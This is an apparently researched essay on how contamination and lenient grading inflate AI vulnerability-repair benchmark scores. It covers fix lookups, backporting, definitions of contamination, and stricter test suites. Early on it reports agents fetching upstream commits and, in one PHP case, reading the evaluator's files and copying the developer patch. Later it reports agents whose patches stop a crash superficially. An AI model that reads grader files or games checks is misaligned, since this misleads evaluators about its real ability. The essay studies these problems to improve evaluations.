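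In the first case, the agent had web access, the default setting. The flaw was in xz, a compression library written in Go, where a function that reads a number could keep reading input without limit. The agent's first four tool calls were web fetches about this function, and the fourth retrieved the upstream commit. Eleven turns later, the agent submitted a fix that passed both the proof of concept and the maintainers' own test. In its final message, it cited the URL it had fetched and compared the patch to a fix in Go's standard library.

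The second case involved bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous code from HTML. An old bug had returned, and the bug report included the number of the earlier issue. The agent searched the git history for that number with a single command and found a commit that changed a function call in the same way the maintainers would later change it again. The agent's edits followed that commit almost line for line.

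In the third case, a bug in PHP's debugger, the researchers had told the agent to consult a directory for information about the task, but that directory also held the evaluator's files. The agent's first six tool calls went to this directory, where a configuration file gave the location of the developer patch. The agent then made edits textually identical to the patch. Across the team's whole dataset, this kind of misplaced access appeared in about 5% of cases.

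The logs show where each agent found a fix, but not whether it needed to look it up. The three flaws date from 2020 to 2024, so Sonnet 4.5 may have been trained on all the patches. Repeating each task with the lookup blocked would show how much it contributed.

Le and colleagues call the bluemonday agent's search a perfectly reasonable way to understand a returning bug and say that a human developer would do exactly the same. They blame the test, which included the answer along with the problem, and do not accuse the agent of cheating.

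This defence is strongest for bluemonday, because the older commit was in the history before anyone reported that the bug had returned. A developer facing the problem for the first time could have used it too. But the PHP patch existed only because the maintainers had already solved the problem, so an agent repairing a new flaw would have no such patch to read.

Le and colleagues argue that recall can't be the main explanation for their results overall. Many patches that stopped the proof of concept failed the tests that the maintainers had added with their fix, which a faithfully recalled patch would have passed. This is a good argument against verbatim recall in the failed cases, but a model could still have remembered the cause of a flaw and repaired it badly.

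### Keeping the fix out of reach

Using recent vulnerabilities does not stop models from looking for the existing fix. 1Password tested two models on six vulnerabilities disclosed so recently that the fixes were unlikely to be in any training data. Each model wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, for a total of 6,480. In 400 of these attempts (6.2%), the model appeared to look for the upstream patch, and 1Password excluded those attempts from its results.

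The exclusions matter little for the overall result. Of the 6,080 remaining patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw without side effects. Counting all the excluded attempts as failures would lower that share to 24.4%, and counting them all as successes would raise it to 30.6%. The result for a single vulnerability could shift much more if most of the excluded attempts were for that vulnerability.

Other testers restrict the agent's tools. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) describes CVE-Bench, a set of 20 vulnerabilities in Python projects. Its author let agents only read, search and edit files and run the project's tests. Agents had no shell access, because with a shell they could run any command, including ones that search the git history, find reference solutions on GitHub or scrape the web.

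That restriction also blocks legitimate work, such as running the patched code on a hostile input. Two Poolside models tried to use the missing shell in 22 of their 120 runs, sometimes for several turns in a row, with only 20 turns allowed per task. Some of their failures may therefore be due to the missing shell rather than a lack of skill at repair.

Le and colleagues keep the shell in their standard setup but limit what the agent can reach through it. They replace the git history with a single commit, store the evaluator's files where the agent can't read them, and allow network connections only to the model. Disabling the web-search tool alone would not be enough, because an agent can download a page from the shell. Deleting only the commits made after the vulnerable version would not be enough either, because the bluemonday agent copied from an older commit.

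Many existing tests let agents look up the fix. Of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed, six keep the full git history, and none blocks internet access at the network level. One of the six is SEC-bench, which supplied the tasks for *PatchBench*'s memorization study. In that study, repair agents wrote near-copies of the developer patch more often than models working alone. The difference could come from recall or from better knowledge of the code. Unless *PatchBench* removed the git history first, it could also come from agents looking up the fix. One could check the agents' logs for such searches.

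### Backporting with the patch in hand

Backporting a security fix consists of adapting a published patch to an older release of the same program. Maintainers do this because many users stay on older releases, and a backport spares them an upgrade to a new major version. However, *BackportBench* (2025) cites research showing that backports are infrequent and often late.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of how developers find and repair bugs in operating system kernels, calls backporting "transfer rather than synthesis" because the original patch already contains the correct fix. It reports that language models repaired at most 6% of 80 hard kernel crashes. FixMorph, an older tool that uses no language model, derives an editing rule from the original patch and correctly backported 75% of 350 patches. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the original patch helps, because the crashes were hard.

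The value of the original patch depends on how much the target code differs. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 634 C and C++ patches that maintainers had carried to other versions, branches or repositories. The best tool was PortGPT, an agent built on GPT-4o. In the main comparison, it received the original patch and the function that needed changing. All the cases date from 2024 or later, after GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have recalled the target project's own version of the fix. TSBPort uses no language model and instead analyses how the parts of a program depend on each other.

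| Change needed to fit the target | Cases | PortGPT | TSBPort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 85.2% | 35.8% |
| A different location only | 297 | 74.4% | 21.2% |
| Different names or syntax | 79 | 49.4% | 7.6% |
| Different logic or structure | 96 | 24.0% | 10.4% |

These scores measure agreement with the patch that the target's maintainers adopted. A tool's patch had to match theirs exactly or come close enough to pass a series of structural checks and a manual review. This undercounts correct patches written differently, which are most likely when the code needs extensive changes. Yang and colleagues also ran PortGPT's patches for 45 cases with working tests. In the 12 cases that needed structural changes, only 2 patches were exact matches, but 6 stopped the attack and passed the maintainers' test. The strict scoring may also help explain why FixMorph scored only 28.1% on a different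 sample of kernel patches.

Even so, the table shows that recalling the original patch is not always enough. PortGPT had the developer patch in its prompt, which is at least as good as remembering it perfectly, and still failed in most cases that needed structural changes. Newer models should do better than GPT-4o, but only by adapting the patch better, since the tool already has the patch.

The agent's design also makes a large difference. SWE-agent, a general-purpose coding agent, passed both checks on 17 of the 45 cases with working tests, while PortGPT passed on 36 using the same model. Up to four rounds of corrections based on failed builds and tests raised PortGPT's total only to 37.

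To find out why ports fail, Yang and colleagues examined 120 unsuccessful attempts at the two harder kinds of change. In 45% of them, the patch was malformed, empty where an edit was needed, in the wrong place or full of unrelated edits. In another 39%, the tool changed only some of the functions or files it needed to. Substituting the right names seems to be a small part of the difficulty, since only 15% failed because the patch used a name that the target lacked or that worked differently there.

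One of the incomplete ports involved io_uring, a part of the Linux kernel that handles input and output. The original patch adds an option rather than fixing a named flaw, but porting it poses the same problem as porting a security fix. The patch stores a new setting, `iowait`, in a structure called `ext_arg`. The kernel of GrapheneOS, a separate project, lacks this structure, so the setting has to pass as an argument through a chain of four functions. PortGPT could take the new condition from the original patch, but it had to work out the chain from the GrapheneOS code. It made only two edits, both to header files, with one wrong value, and omitted all eight edits to the code that would use the setting.

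### Copies of the same flaw

Developers also copy code between projects, along with any flaws in it. *VulCoCo* (2025) describes a function in the `file` project that enlarges a block of memory without checking whether the calculated size overflows, a flaw published as CVE-2015-8865. The researchers found a copy of the function with the same flaw in another project, radare2. Existing detection tools had missed the copy because of small edits to its name and formatting.

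To repair such a copy, a system first has to find it and establish that it is still vulnerable. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent End-to-End Vulnerability Management for Mitigating Recurring Vulnerabilities*, built a system called MAVM for the whole process:

1. GPT-4o reads a known vulnerability and its patch, and writes a report on the root cause, the chain of events that triggers the flaw and how the patch works. It condenses this into a list of conditions to check.
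2. Two fast search tools look for similar code in the target project.
3. One agent translates the conditions into the target's terms, and another checks whether they hold there.
4. A further agent compares the functions involved in the original patch with their counterparts in the target, because a function with the same name may behave differently.
5. An agent writes the new patch, and another checks it and sends it back if it finds a problem.

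In the experiment on fix patterns, Liu and colleagues gave models past fixes for other vulnerabilities. MAVM retrieves the fix for the same flaw, so the model has less of the fix to work out and can focus on the differences between the two programs.

The test set contained 78 cases from 13 repositories in which developers had carried a patch from one codebase to another. MAVM found and repaired 51 of them (65%), and its repair accuracy was 31.9% to 45.2% higher than that of the other systems, which included GPT-4o and two tools for porting patches. This is good evidence that knowledge of one vulnerability can help a system repair copies of it. It is weaker evidence that the models can make these repairs by reasoning alone, because the target projects had already published their own fixes and the models may have trained on some of them.

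### One fix and a different limit

The xz flaw from the Northwestern study shows that a fix that works in one program can be wrong for another. According to NIST's *CVE-2021-29482*, the same issue had recently appeared in Go's standard library, which explains why the agent compared its patch with the library's. A developer working on xz before its maintainers published a patch could therefore have started from the Go fix.

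Both functions read a varint, a format that stores small numbers in fewer bytes than large ones. Each byte holds seven bits of the number, and its eighth bit indicates whether another byte follows. If an attacker sends a long run of bytes that all announce another one, the function keeps reading. The fix by Griesemer and Valsorda, in *encoding/binary*, makes Go's function return its overflow error after at most ten bytes. That limit comes from the size of the largest number the function accepts. For a number of *b* bits,

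maximum number of bytes = *b* / 7, rounded up

For 64 bits, this gives 10. The first nine bytes supply 63 bits, so the tenth can add only one.

Go's maintainers also added Griesemer and Valsorda's fix to the 1.14 release branch. The limit is the same there, so a model that recalled the original patch or looked it up would have little left to work out.

Suppose a third project has copied the function for a file format in which lengths must fit in 20 bits, so none can exceed about a million. Its version also returns the number of bytes it has read, so the caller knows where the next field begins. This project is invented, but Go's own code contains another version of the function that reads from a block of bytes instead of a stream and returns an extra integer (Go, 2025).

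| Part of the fix | Go's library | Third project | Where the model can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic idea | Stop after the longest valid number | The same | Recall, a lookup or general advice |
| Most bytes allowed | 10 | 3 | Calculation from the 20-bit limit |
| Largest value of the last byte | 1 | 63 | Calculation from the six bits left over |
| Response to a number that is too long | Return an error | Return an error and a suitable byte count | The code that calls the function |

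A model that copied the limit of 10 would still stop the endless input, so its patch would pass the original proof of concept. But the program would then accept numbers up to ten bytes long, which can be far larger than the million that the format allows. If the program reserves memory according to the length it reads, a tiny file could make it request more memory than the computer has.

A four-byte number would expose the mistake, because a copied limit would accept it when a correct adaptation would reject it. Passing that test would be good evidence that the model had worked out the limit from the target's format. The idea of limiting the loop could still have come from Go's patch, xz's patch, or the common advice to bound any loop that an attacker's input controls.

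## Where contamination begins

A model trained on Go's patch may have learned to limit any loop that reads a number from untrusted input. It may also have learned that Go's limit is ten bytes, which helps only with 64-bit numbers. Whether this knowledge contaminates a test depends on what the tester wants to conclude from the score.

The argument for this view has three premises:

1. A test contains a sample of tasks from a larger population, such as 100 SQL injection flaws out of all those in web applications.
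2. The tester uses the score to support a claim about that population, for example that the model repairs 80% of such flaws.
3. Exposure contaminates the test when it raises the score on the sampled tasks more than it raises the score on the rest of the population.

The first two premises describe ordinary testing. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also treats a benchmark as a sample from a space of questions, and asks how far its score can be trusted as a sign of general ability. The third premise gives a quantity that a tester could in principle measure:

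contamination = (gain on the sampled tasks) − (gain on the rest of the population)

Each gain is the success rate with the exposure minus the success rate without it. Suppose a model that has never read about parameterized queries repairs 30% of injection flaws, and that tutorials raise this to 80%, both in the test and elsewhere. The gains are equal, so contamination is zero and the score of 80% is accurate. The model then trains on the developer patches for the 100 sampled flaws. Its success rate rises to 95% on those flaws and 81% on others. Contamination is now 15 − 1 = 14 points, which is exactly how much the score of 95% overstates the model's ability on other injection flaws. (These figures are invented.)

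The same exposure can contaminate a test for one purpose and not for another:

| What the tester concludes from the score | Knowledge of parameterized queries | Knowledge of the tested projects' patches |
|---|---|---|
| The model can repair SQL injection in programs it has never seen | Does not contaminate | Contaminates |
| The model can devise a remedy for a class of flaws that nobody has documented | Contaminates | Contaminates |
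| The model can repair these 100 flaws | Does not contaminate | Does not contaminate |

In the last row, the sample is the whole population, so the score can't be an overstatement. The middle row is a case where general knowledge does contaminate the result. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of school maths problems. A model that has seen three problems of one type may have to reason through the fourth, but a model that has seen 10,000 can complete the next one by repeating a familiar pattern. The same applies to parameterized queries, so a perfect score on injection flaws is poor evidence that a model can work out an unfamiliar remedy by reasoning.

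### Choosing the population

General knowledge can also distort comparisons between models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models on two popular benchmarks. With the same training compute, models released after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on general knowledge questions and 19 points higher on school maths than earlier models. They then trained every model on the same practice material for each type of task, and both differences fell to about half a point.

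They don't consider such practice cheating, and a model that has had more of it really is better at the task. But its lead is not evidence of a better design. Likewise, a model trained on thousands of security exercises may repair injection flaws better than other models without learning about a new class of flaw any faster.

Whether a test is contaminated can depend on how broadly the tester defines the population. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of story-form reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both that half and the half left out of training. The exposure would therefore not contaminate a claim about other MuSR puzzles.

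However, accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed between 28% and 30%, which suggests that the exposure would contaminate a claim about this kind of reasoning in general. This evidence is weak because the model was close to guessing on those puzzles both before and after the exposure. With short Python exercises, training on reworked items also raised accuracy on a related benchmark from 55.3% to 67.0%.

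If most of a patching benchmark's tasks come from image and video decoders, a model might learn what flaws in decoders look like and do well on every task, including those it has never seen. Its score would be accurate for decoders but too high for C programs in general.

### The strict rule

Some researchers prefer a simpler rule that any exposure to the answer disqualifies a task. OpenAI argues that developers should never train a model on the problems and solutions they use to evaluate it. It compares such training to showing students the questions and answers before an exam. Even students who don't memorize the answers will do better than those who never saw them.

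Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, call training on a benchmark's test items the worst kind of contamination. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that tests of how models handle new problems also need assurance that the model has never seen anything too close to the tasks. In vulnerability repair, Camporese and Massacci similarly treat leakage as possible for any fix that was public before the model's release. The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for automated repair systems, avoided published fixes. According to *PatchBench*, they had experts write 63 vulnerabilities by hand.

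Much of the research on language models and security would fail the strict rule. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences. They define data leakage as training on data that is not normally available in practice, or on data contaminated with possible test data. They found definite, partial or likely leakage in 47 papers (65%), and only 10 of those discussed it.

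In 27 of the 47, the reviewers had no direct evidence and marked leakage as likely. They would do so, for instance, if the test data had been online before the training cutoff of a model trained on web-scale data. This shows that the model could have seen the test data, but not that seeing it raised the score.

The strongest objection to the strict rule is that it has no natural boundary. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) point out in *ConStat* that models have probably seen samples of almost any task because they train on so much of the internet. If a tutorial on bounds checks counts as exposure to the answer for the image library's flaw, the rule disqualifies every flaw with a well-known remedy. If only the developer patch counts, the rule misses an advisory that explains the same fix in words. Exposure may also have no effect. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) note in *Are Large Language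 Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* that finding a text in the training data does not show that the model memorized it.

Defenders of the strict rule can reply that it is a precaution, because dropping a clean task usually loses one data point, while keeping a contaminated one can bias the result. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) provide some support in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. When they ignored matches that were rare in the training data, they missed contamination that affected scores, and even a single occurrence mattered for nearly all of their 13 benchmarks.

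This is a good reason to exclude exposed tasks when nobody can measure the effect of exposure, but exposure and contamination are still different things. A drawback of excluding exposed tasks is that the remaining ones may be unusual when only very recent flaws qualify.

### Guidance for security research

Evertz and colleagues recommend using only test data from after the model's training cutoff where possible. If the data spans the cutoff, they suggest comparing scores on the older and newer parts, although in one sentence they wrongly treat a drop on the newer part as a sign of no leakage. If the data is all older or the dates are unclear, they recommend probing the model for memorized text. Of these checks, comparing scores comes closest to measuring contamination in the sense of the third premise, because it tests for an effect on performance.

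They also leaked test data deliberately, adding growing shares of the test set to the training data of CodeT5+, a small code model they trained to detect vulnerabilities. Adding 20% of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, and further leakage raised it almost in proportion. This is what one would expect if the model mainly memorized the leaked items. If it had learned something that also helped with the other items, most of the improvement would probably have come early.

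Evertz and colleagues gave seven existing models the first half of each of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from the PrimeVul collection. No model completed any of them, even approximately. They call this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely, but a model may fail to reproduce text it trained on, or may retain what caused a flaw without retaining the wording of the commit message.

In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) criticizes a 1Password report on AI-written patches for not citing *Chasing Shadows* and for containing some of the pitfalls it describes. Hussain does not specify which pitfalls.

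### Excess performance

Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination by its effect. On their view, a model is contaminated if its performance on a benchmark is artificially high and does not generalize, however that came about. To detect this, they compare the benchmark with a similar reference benchmark and use other models to correct for differences in difficulty:

δ = (score on the benchmark) − (score expected from the reference benchmark)

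In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Other models' results suggest it should score 37% on the harder original benchmark. It actually scores 72%, so δ, the difference, is 35 points.

The choice of reference benchmark determines what kind of contamination the test can find. Dekoninck and colleagues distinguish three kinds, and each has a counterpart in patching:

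| Reference benchmark | What an excess shows | Counterpart in patching |
|---|---|---|
| The same items, reworded | The model depends on the exact wording | The same flaws in rewritten code |
| New items of the same type | The model knows the particular items | Flaws from the same projects and weakness classes, fixed after the cutoff |
| Another benchmark for the same skill | The model's gains are specific to one benchmark | Flaws that another team collected from other projects |

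In a test on deliberately contaminated models, the method detected 98% of those whose gains did not carry over to new items of the same type.

Singh and colleagues also judge contamination by whether it gives a model an undue advantage. They estimate that advantage by subtracting the model's score on items with no trace in the training data from its score on the whole benchmark. If a model repairs 60% of all flaws but only 52% of those without a trace, the estimated advantage is 8 points. They acknowledge that this difference is only a correlation. The estimate could easily mislead for patches, because simple fixes to popular libraries may be both easier to write and more widely copied.

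Contamination produces no excess performance when every model has had the same exposure, which is a serious objection to measuring it that way. Popular C projects are probably in the training data of all the leading models. If recall adds 15 points to every model's score on old flaws, the correction for difficulty will treat old flaws as 15 points easier, and no model will look contaminated. Dekoninck and colleagues accept that contaminated reference models make their test less sensitive. Model rankings could also be misleading. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that exposed items become worse at distinguishing strong models from weak ones, as would happen if every model could recall the mail server's patch.

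This is a problem with the measurement rather than the definition. The third premise compares a model's performance with how it would have performed without the exposure, so a gain that all models share still counts. Testers can estimate that gain using reference models that finished training before the fixes appeared, or matched controls from after every model's cutoff.

### A working fix from any source

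A defender might object that contamination doesn't matter, because an organization with a vulnerable server needs a patch that works, whether the model reasoned its way to the patch or remembered it. Some evaluations score repairs in line with this view. *AgenticRepair* counts a repair as correct if the code compiles, the proof of concept no longer triggers an error and no new detectable errors appear. Its agent also receives information from the project's commit history, although removing that information lowered the success rate by only about 2 percentage points.

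Published fixes are useful to defenders. *PatchHolmes* (2026) describes matching each disclosed vulnerability to the commit that fixes it as the basis of vulnerability management. That link can be missing for years, and the public description often shares few words with the commit message. A model that recalled which commit fixed which flaw would be valuable, as would one that recalled a patch while backporting it.

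A score earned by recall isn't evidence of how well a model can fix flaws that have no published fix. A defender who only wants to install existing fixes faster doesn't need that evidence. For that purpose, the relevant population is all vulnerabilities with published fixes, and recall is one of the abilities the test should measure.

Contamination can affect even this narrower claim. If the test consists of famous CVEs that appear in dozens of articles and datasets, and the model remembers their patches far better than those of obscure ones, the score will overstate how often it can supply a published fix. The defender should also compare the model with a search tool, because a patch retrieved from the project's repository has a source they can check.

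### Hard cases

Suppose a tutorial on bounds checks uses the image library's CVE as its example, and the same CVE is in the test. Only the example contaminates the test, because its names and limit help with that CVE alone, while the general lesson helps with every missing bounds check. To measure the contamination, a tester could train one model on the original tutorial and another on a version with a different CVE as its example, then compare their success rates on the image library. The rates might not differ for such a simple fix.

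An advisory that describes a fix in words causes contamination to the extent that it supplies details the general fix pattern leaves open. "Fixed a buffer overflow" adds almost nothing to a crash report. But if the mail server's advisory explains that a timer in another file still points to the session record, a model that recalls this has the hardest part of the repair without having seen any of the patch.

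*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes a comparable case outside security, in which one task was to name the weekday for a given date. The test records were not in the training data, but 844 unrelated records contained the same pairs of dates and weekdays, so a model could recall the answer instead of calculating it. Filters that look for copied text do little to catch this kind of overlap. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filters to programming exercises equivalent to test items, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the exercises.

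A near-identical flaw in a sister project is harder to judge, because developers really do copy code and a model that knows the sister project's fix can use it in practice. What matters is whether such copies are as common in the test as in the population. Suppose a model repairs 90% of flaws whose twin has a published fix and 40% of the others:

- If 30% of the test's flaws have a twin, the score is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%.
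- If only 5% of the flaws in the population have one, the true rate is 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 40% = 42.5%.

The test then overstates the model's ability by 12.5 points, even though every repair is useful. Removing the flaws that have twins may not be enough to correct this. Spiesberger and colleagues added reworked versions of MuSR puzzles to ordinary training data, at a rate per puzzle that they estimate to be natural. Accuracy also rose by 10 to 11 points on puzzles that had no reworked version.

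A model may also recall which function was at fault without recalling the developer patch. This contaminates a test in which finding the fault is part of the task. In mruby, for example, knowing that the cause lies in the compiler would save most of the work. Recalling the function gives no advantage if the prompt already contains it. Similarity scores can't detect this kind of help, and *PatchBench* limits its memorization study to reproduced patches because contamination can take other forms.

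General familiarity with a project differs from recalling a specific fix because it helps with every flaw in that project. Ramos and colleagues suggest that it could lead to better patches and do not consider it a problem in itself. Familiarity with mruby contaminates a claim about programs the model has never seen, but not a claim about further flaws in mruby.

Finally, the fix pattern may be so common that the developer's patch is the only sensible way to write it. The model may have memorized the image library's check, but if it would have written the same line anyway, recall adds nothing to its score. In that case, there is recall without contamination. Ramos and colleagues found that models correctly predicted the next five tokens an average of 47% of the time for Java and 48% for Python in repositories from 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen. Common coding patterns probably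 explain this. Under the strict rule, a tester would discard the image library's flaw if the patch was in the training data. A tester who measures excess performance could keep it, as long as the claim is about flaws with equally standard fixes.

### An engineer who has read the advisory

Nobody considers it cheating for an engineer to read the advisory before repairing a flaw. Companies hire security engineers partly because they have read hundreds of advisories and can apply what they learned to the next flaw. But an interviewer who asked a candidate to repair the mail server would want to set a different problem if the candidate had read about its timer the night before. The same knowledge that helps an engineer repair the server at work would make the candidate look better at diagnosing unfamiliar flaws than they are.

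Ramos and colleagues define leakage as the use in training of information that would not normally be available when the model makes its prediction. The maintainers who receive the first report of a flaw have no advisory to read, but an administrator who repairs an old release six months later does. Training on the advisory is therefore leakage if the test is meant to measure the maintainers' job, but not if it is meant to measure the administrator's.

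The comparison with a human engineer fails because a model may have read far more of the advisories. An engineer who has read the advisories for 3 of the 100 flaws in a test can gain at most 3 points from them directly, and the interviewer can ask which ones they were and leave them out. A model may have trained on the advisories for all 100, and outsiders usually can't check. A test built from old CVEs can therefore be fair for the engineer but contaminated for the model, even if both learn from advisories in the same way.

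## What patching scores say about the ability to defend new code

A defender with a newly discovered flaw has a crash or an exploit but no published fix. Fixing the flaw requires finding the faulty logic, choosing a suitable remedy, working out its details from the program's own code, and leaving the program's other behaviour unchanged. A patching score is a good guide to whether a model can do this only if the test required all of these steps.

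Patching scores can overstate how well a model would defend new code, for two unrelated reasons. The model may recall a finished fix without diagnosing the vulnerability, or lenient grading may accept a patch based on a wrong diagnosis. Keeping old patches out of a test addresses recall but doesn't make the grading stricter.

### A familiar check in the wrong place

A model can apply a fix pattern competently and still fail, as the mruby flaw CVE-2022-1276 shows. mruby's compiler turns a Ruby program into bytecode for a virtual machine, where any call with 15 or more arguments must have them packed into an array.

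A wrong limit in the compiler caused one kind of assignment to pass 15 arguments separately. The virtual machine treated the first argument as an array and read memory out of bounds. The maintainers corrected the condition in the compiler.

*PatchBench* compares their patch with one from an agent, which made the virtual machine check that the first argument is an array. Checking a value's type before using it is a standard remedy, and it stopped the crash. But the compiler still produces the wrong bytecode. Other routines in the virtual machine read arguments without the new check, so a similar assignment to an array instead of a string still reads out of bounds. If the first argument is an array, the check succeeds and the program unpacks it as though it were the whole list of arguments, then continues with the wrong data and reports no error.

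The agent's check suited the place where the agent put it, but the agent had not traced the crash back to the compiler. A model that recalled the maintainers' patch would have fixed the bug correctly without diagnosing it, so recall would have raised the score on a task where the model's own ability fell short.

On SEC-bench, which includes this flaw, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol edited a function from the crash report in 81% of its patches. For flaws that the maintainers had fixed elsewhere, it did so in 64%. A patch in a different place from the maintainers' fix isn't necessarily wrong, since some flaws have more than one sound fix. But a tester who runs only the original proof of concept can't tell a sound fix from a guard like the one in mruby.

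### Solve rates under stricter checks

*PatchBench* uses many more inputs to grade its 213 tasks. For each flaw, the team ran two fuzzers, tools that generate large numbers of inputs and run the program on them, for ten minutes each. One stayed close to the path of the original proof of concept, and the other explored more widely. The team kept the inputs that crash the vulnerable program but not the correctly repaired one, along with harmless inputs that crash neither.

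To solve a task, an agent must write a patch that keeps every crashing input from crashing the program. On the harmless inputs, the patched program must produce no new errors and give the same output as the correctly repaired program. It must also pass every unit test that the correctly repaired program passes. The table shows six of the 11 agents tested in a September 2026 study.

| Agent | Stops the original proof of concept | Stops all crashing inputs | Preserves behaviour | Solves the task |
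|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

Across all 11 agents, patches stopped the original proof of concept in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%. Success at stopping the proof of concept is also a poor guide to which agents solve the most tasks. OpenHands with GPT-5 ranked fourth at stopping it but eighth at solving tasks, behind OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 a task increased the share of tasks Codex solved only from 59.2% to 61.5%. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved.

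Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed the stricter checks. In 41 of them, it added an incomplete local check, much as in mruby. Other failed patches changed what the program does. In assimp, a library that reads 3D models, Claude Code prevented an overflow by rewriting a loop, which altered the number of faces in the resulting model. Buttercup, a system built for the AI Cyber Challenge, stopped a crash in the network tool nDPI by deleting the code that extracts details of encrypted connections.

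The gap between 97% and 59% comes from grading. Recall has little to do with it, because near-copies of the reference patches almost disappear on these tasks. A tester could remove all recall from a benchmark and still report 97% for agents that solve 59% of the tasks.

It is less clear how well the 59% applies to other new flaws. The benchmark includes only flaws that developers fixed outside the functions in the crash report. This was true of fewer than a third of the SEC-bench tasks, so agents would probably do better on a typical memory error. But the benchmark's tasks are old flaws in altered programs, and remembering the original diagnosis may have helped agents with some of them. The grading also misses some incomplete fixes. The team reviewed Codex patches that had passed every check and found that 7.1% left part of the root cause in place. OpenAI, which makes Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol,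 helped fund the project, although the finding that two in five of its agent's apparent repairs are wrong does not favor the company.

### Tests that the maintainers wrote

For a stricter check, Le and colleagues used the tests that maintainers add with a fix, which show how the repaired code should treat similar inputs. PHP's `range()` function, for example, used to crash on `range(9.9, [])` because it mistook mixed arguments for strings. One plausible patch raises an error whenever the function is about to treat a non-string as a string. This stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests. But PHP allows `range(9.9, '0')`, which should return a list of numbers. The patch rejects this call, which the maintainers' new test covers.

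The team gave three models the same 112 bugs, and published the results in October 2026:

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes the maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

With Claude Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' new tests. The existing tests caught few of these mistakes. Over the whole period, the score for stopping crashes rose by 12.5 points and the score for satisfying maintainers rose by 16.9, which doesn't support Le and colleagues' conclusion that models are improving faster at stopping crashes. Models still have much more room to improve on the maintainers' tests than on stopping crashes.

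The scores also depended on the prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.0, instructions for building and testing the program raised the share of C and C++ crashes stopped from 72% to 92%. There were only 25 C and C++ bugs, so the gain amounts to five bugs, and the number whose patches passed the maintainers' new tests rose only from seven to nine. The instructions made little difference in Go and Rust, where most projects build in the same way. The higher score is more relevant to maintainers, because they know how to build their own program. A security team repairing somebody else's software may start without that knowledge.

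In Go, the form of the proof of concept mattered more. A readable test program raised the share of crashes stopped from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share of patches that passed the maintainers' new tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. The extra information helped the model stop the crash much more than it helped the model work out what the function should do instead.

A patch that passes the maintainers' tests may still be incomplete, because the maintainers' own fix can be incomplete. *P2Patch* (2026) lists gaps that official CVE fixes left open, and a model that reproduced one of these fixes exactly would reproduce its gap too. In the antisamy project, the commit that closed the gap came 13 days after the official fix, and two releases shipped with the gap in the meantime. Some gaps in other projects were still open in August 2026.

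### Six recent flaws and a disputed score

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a 1Password study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six flaws that became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. Using flaws from this period avoids most of the doubt about whether the models recalled the fixes. The researchers also wanted difficult repairs, so they chose flaws whose official fixes involved several files, functions or code paths.

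Of the patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for instance by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, introduced a new vulnerability, or both. These averages include prompts with misleading guidance, which the team used to simulate developers who had misunderstood the flaw. The share of clean fixes was 31% with correct guidance and 15% when the prompt gave a wrong cause or remedy.

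Trail of Bits, a security company, published a rebuttal in September 2026. Wheeler summarizes its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation: some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix, some prohibited testing, and the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit, excluding cases where the agent seemed to have used the official fix.

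The misleading prompts explain only part of the low score, since the rate of clean fixes was still only 31% with correct guidance. The other objections remain, because an agent with correct guidance may still do worse if it can't test its patch or has less time to reason. 1Password has since acknowledged feedback that its constraints may have held the agents back.

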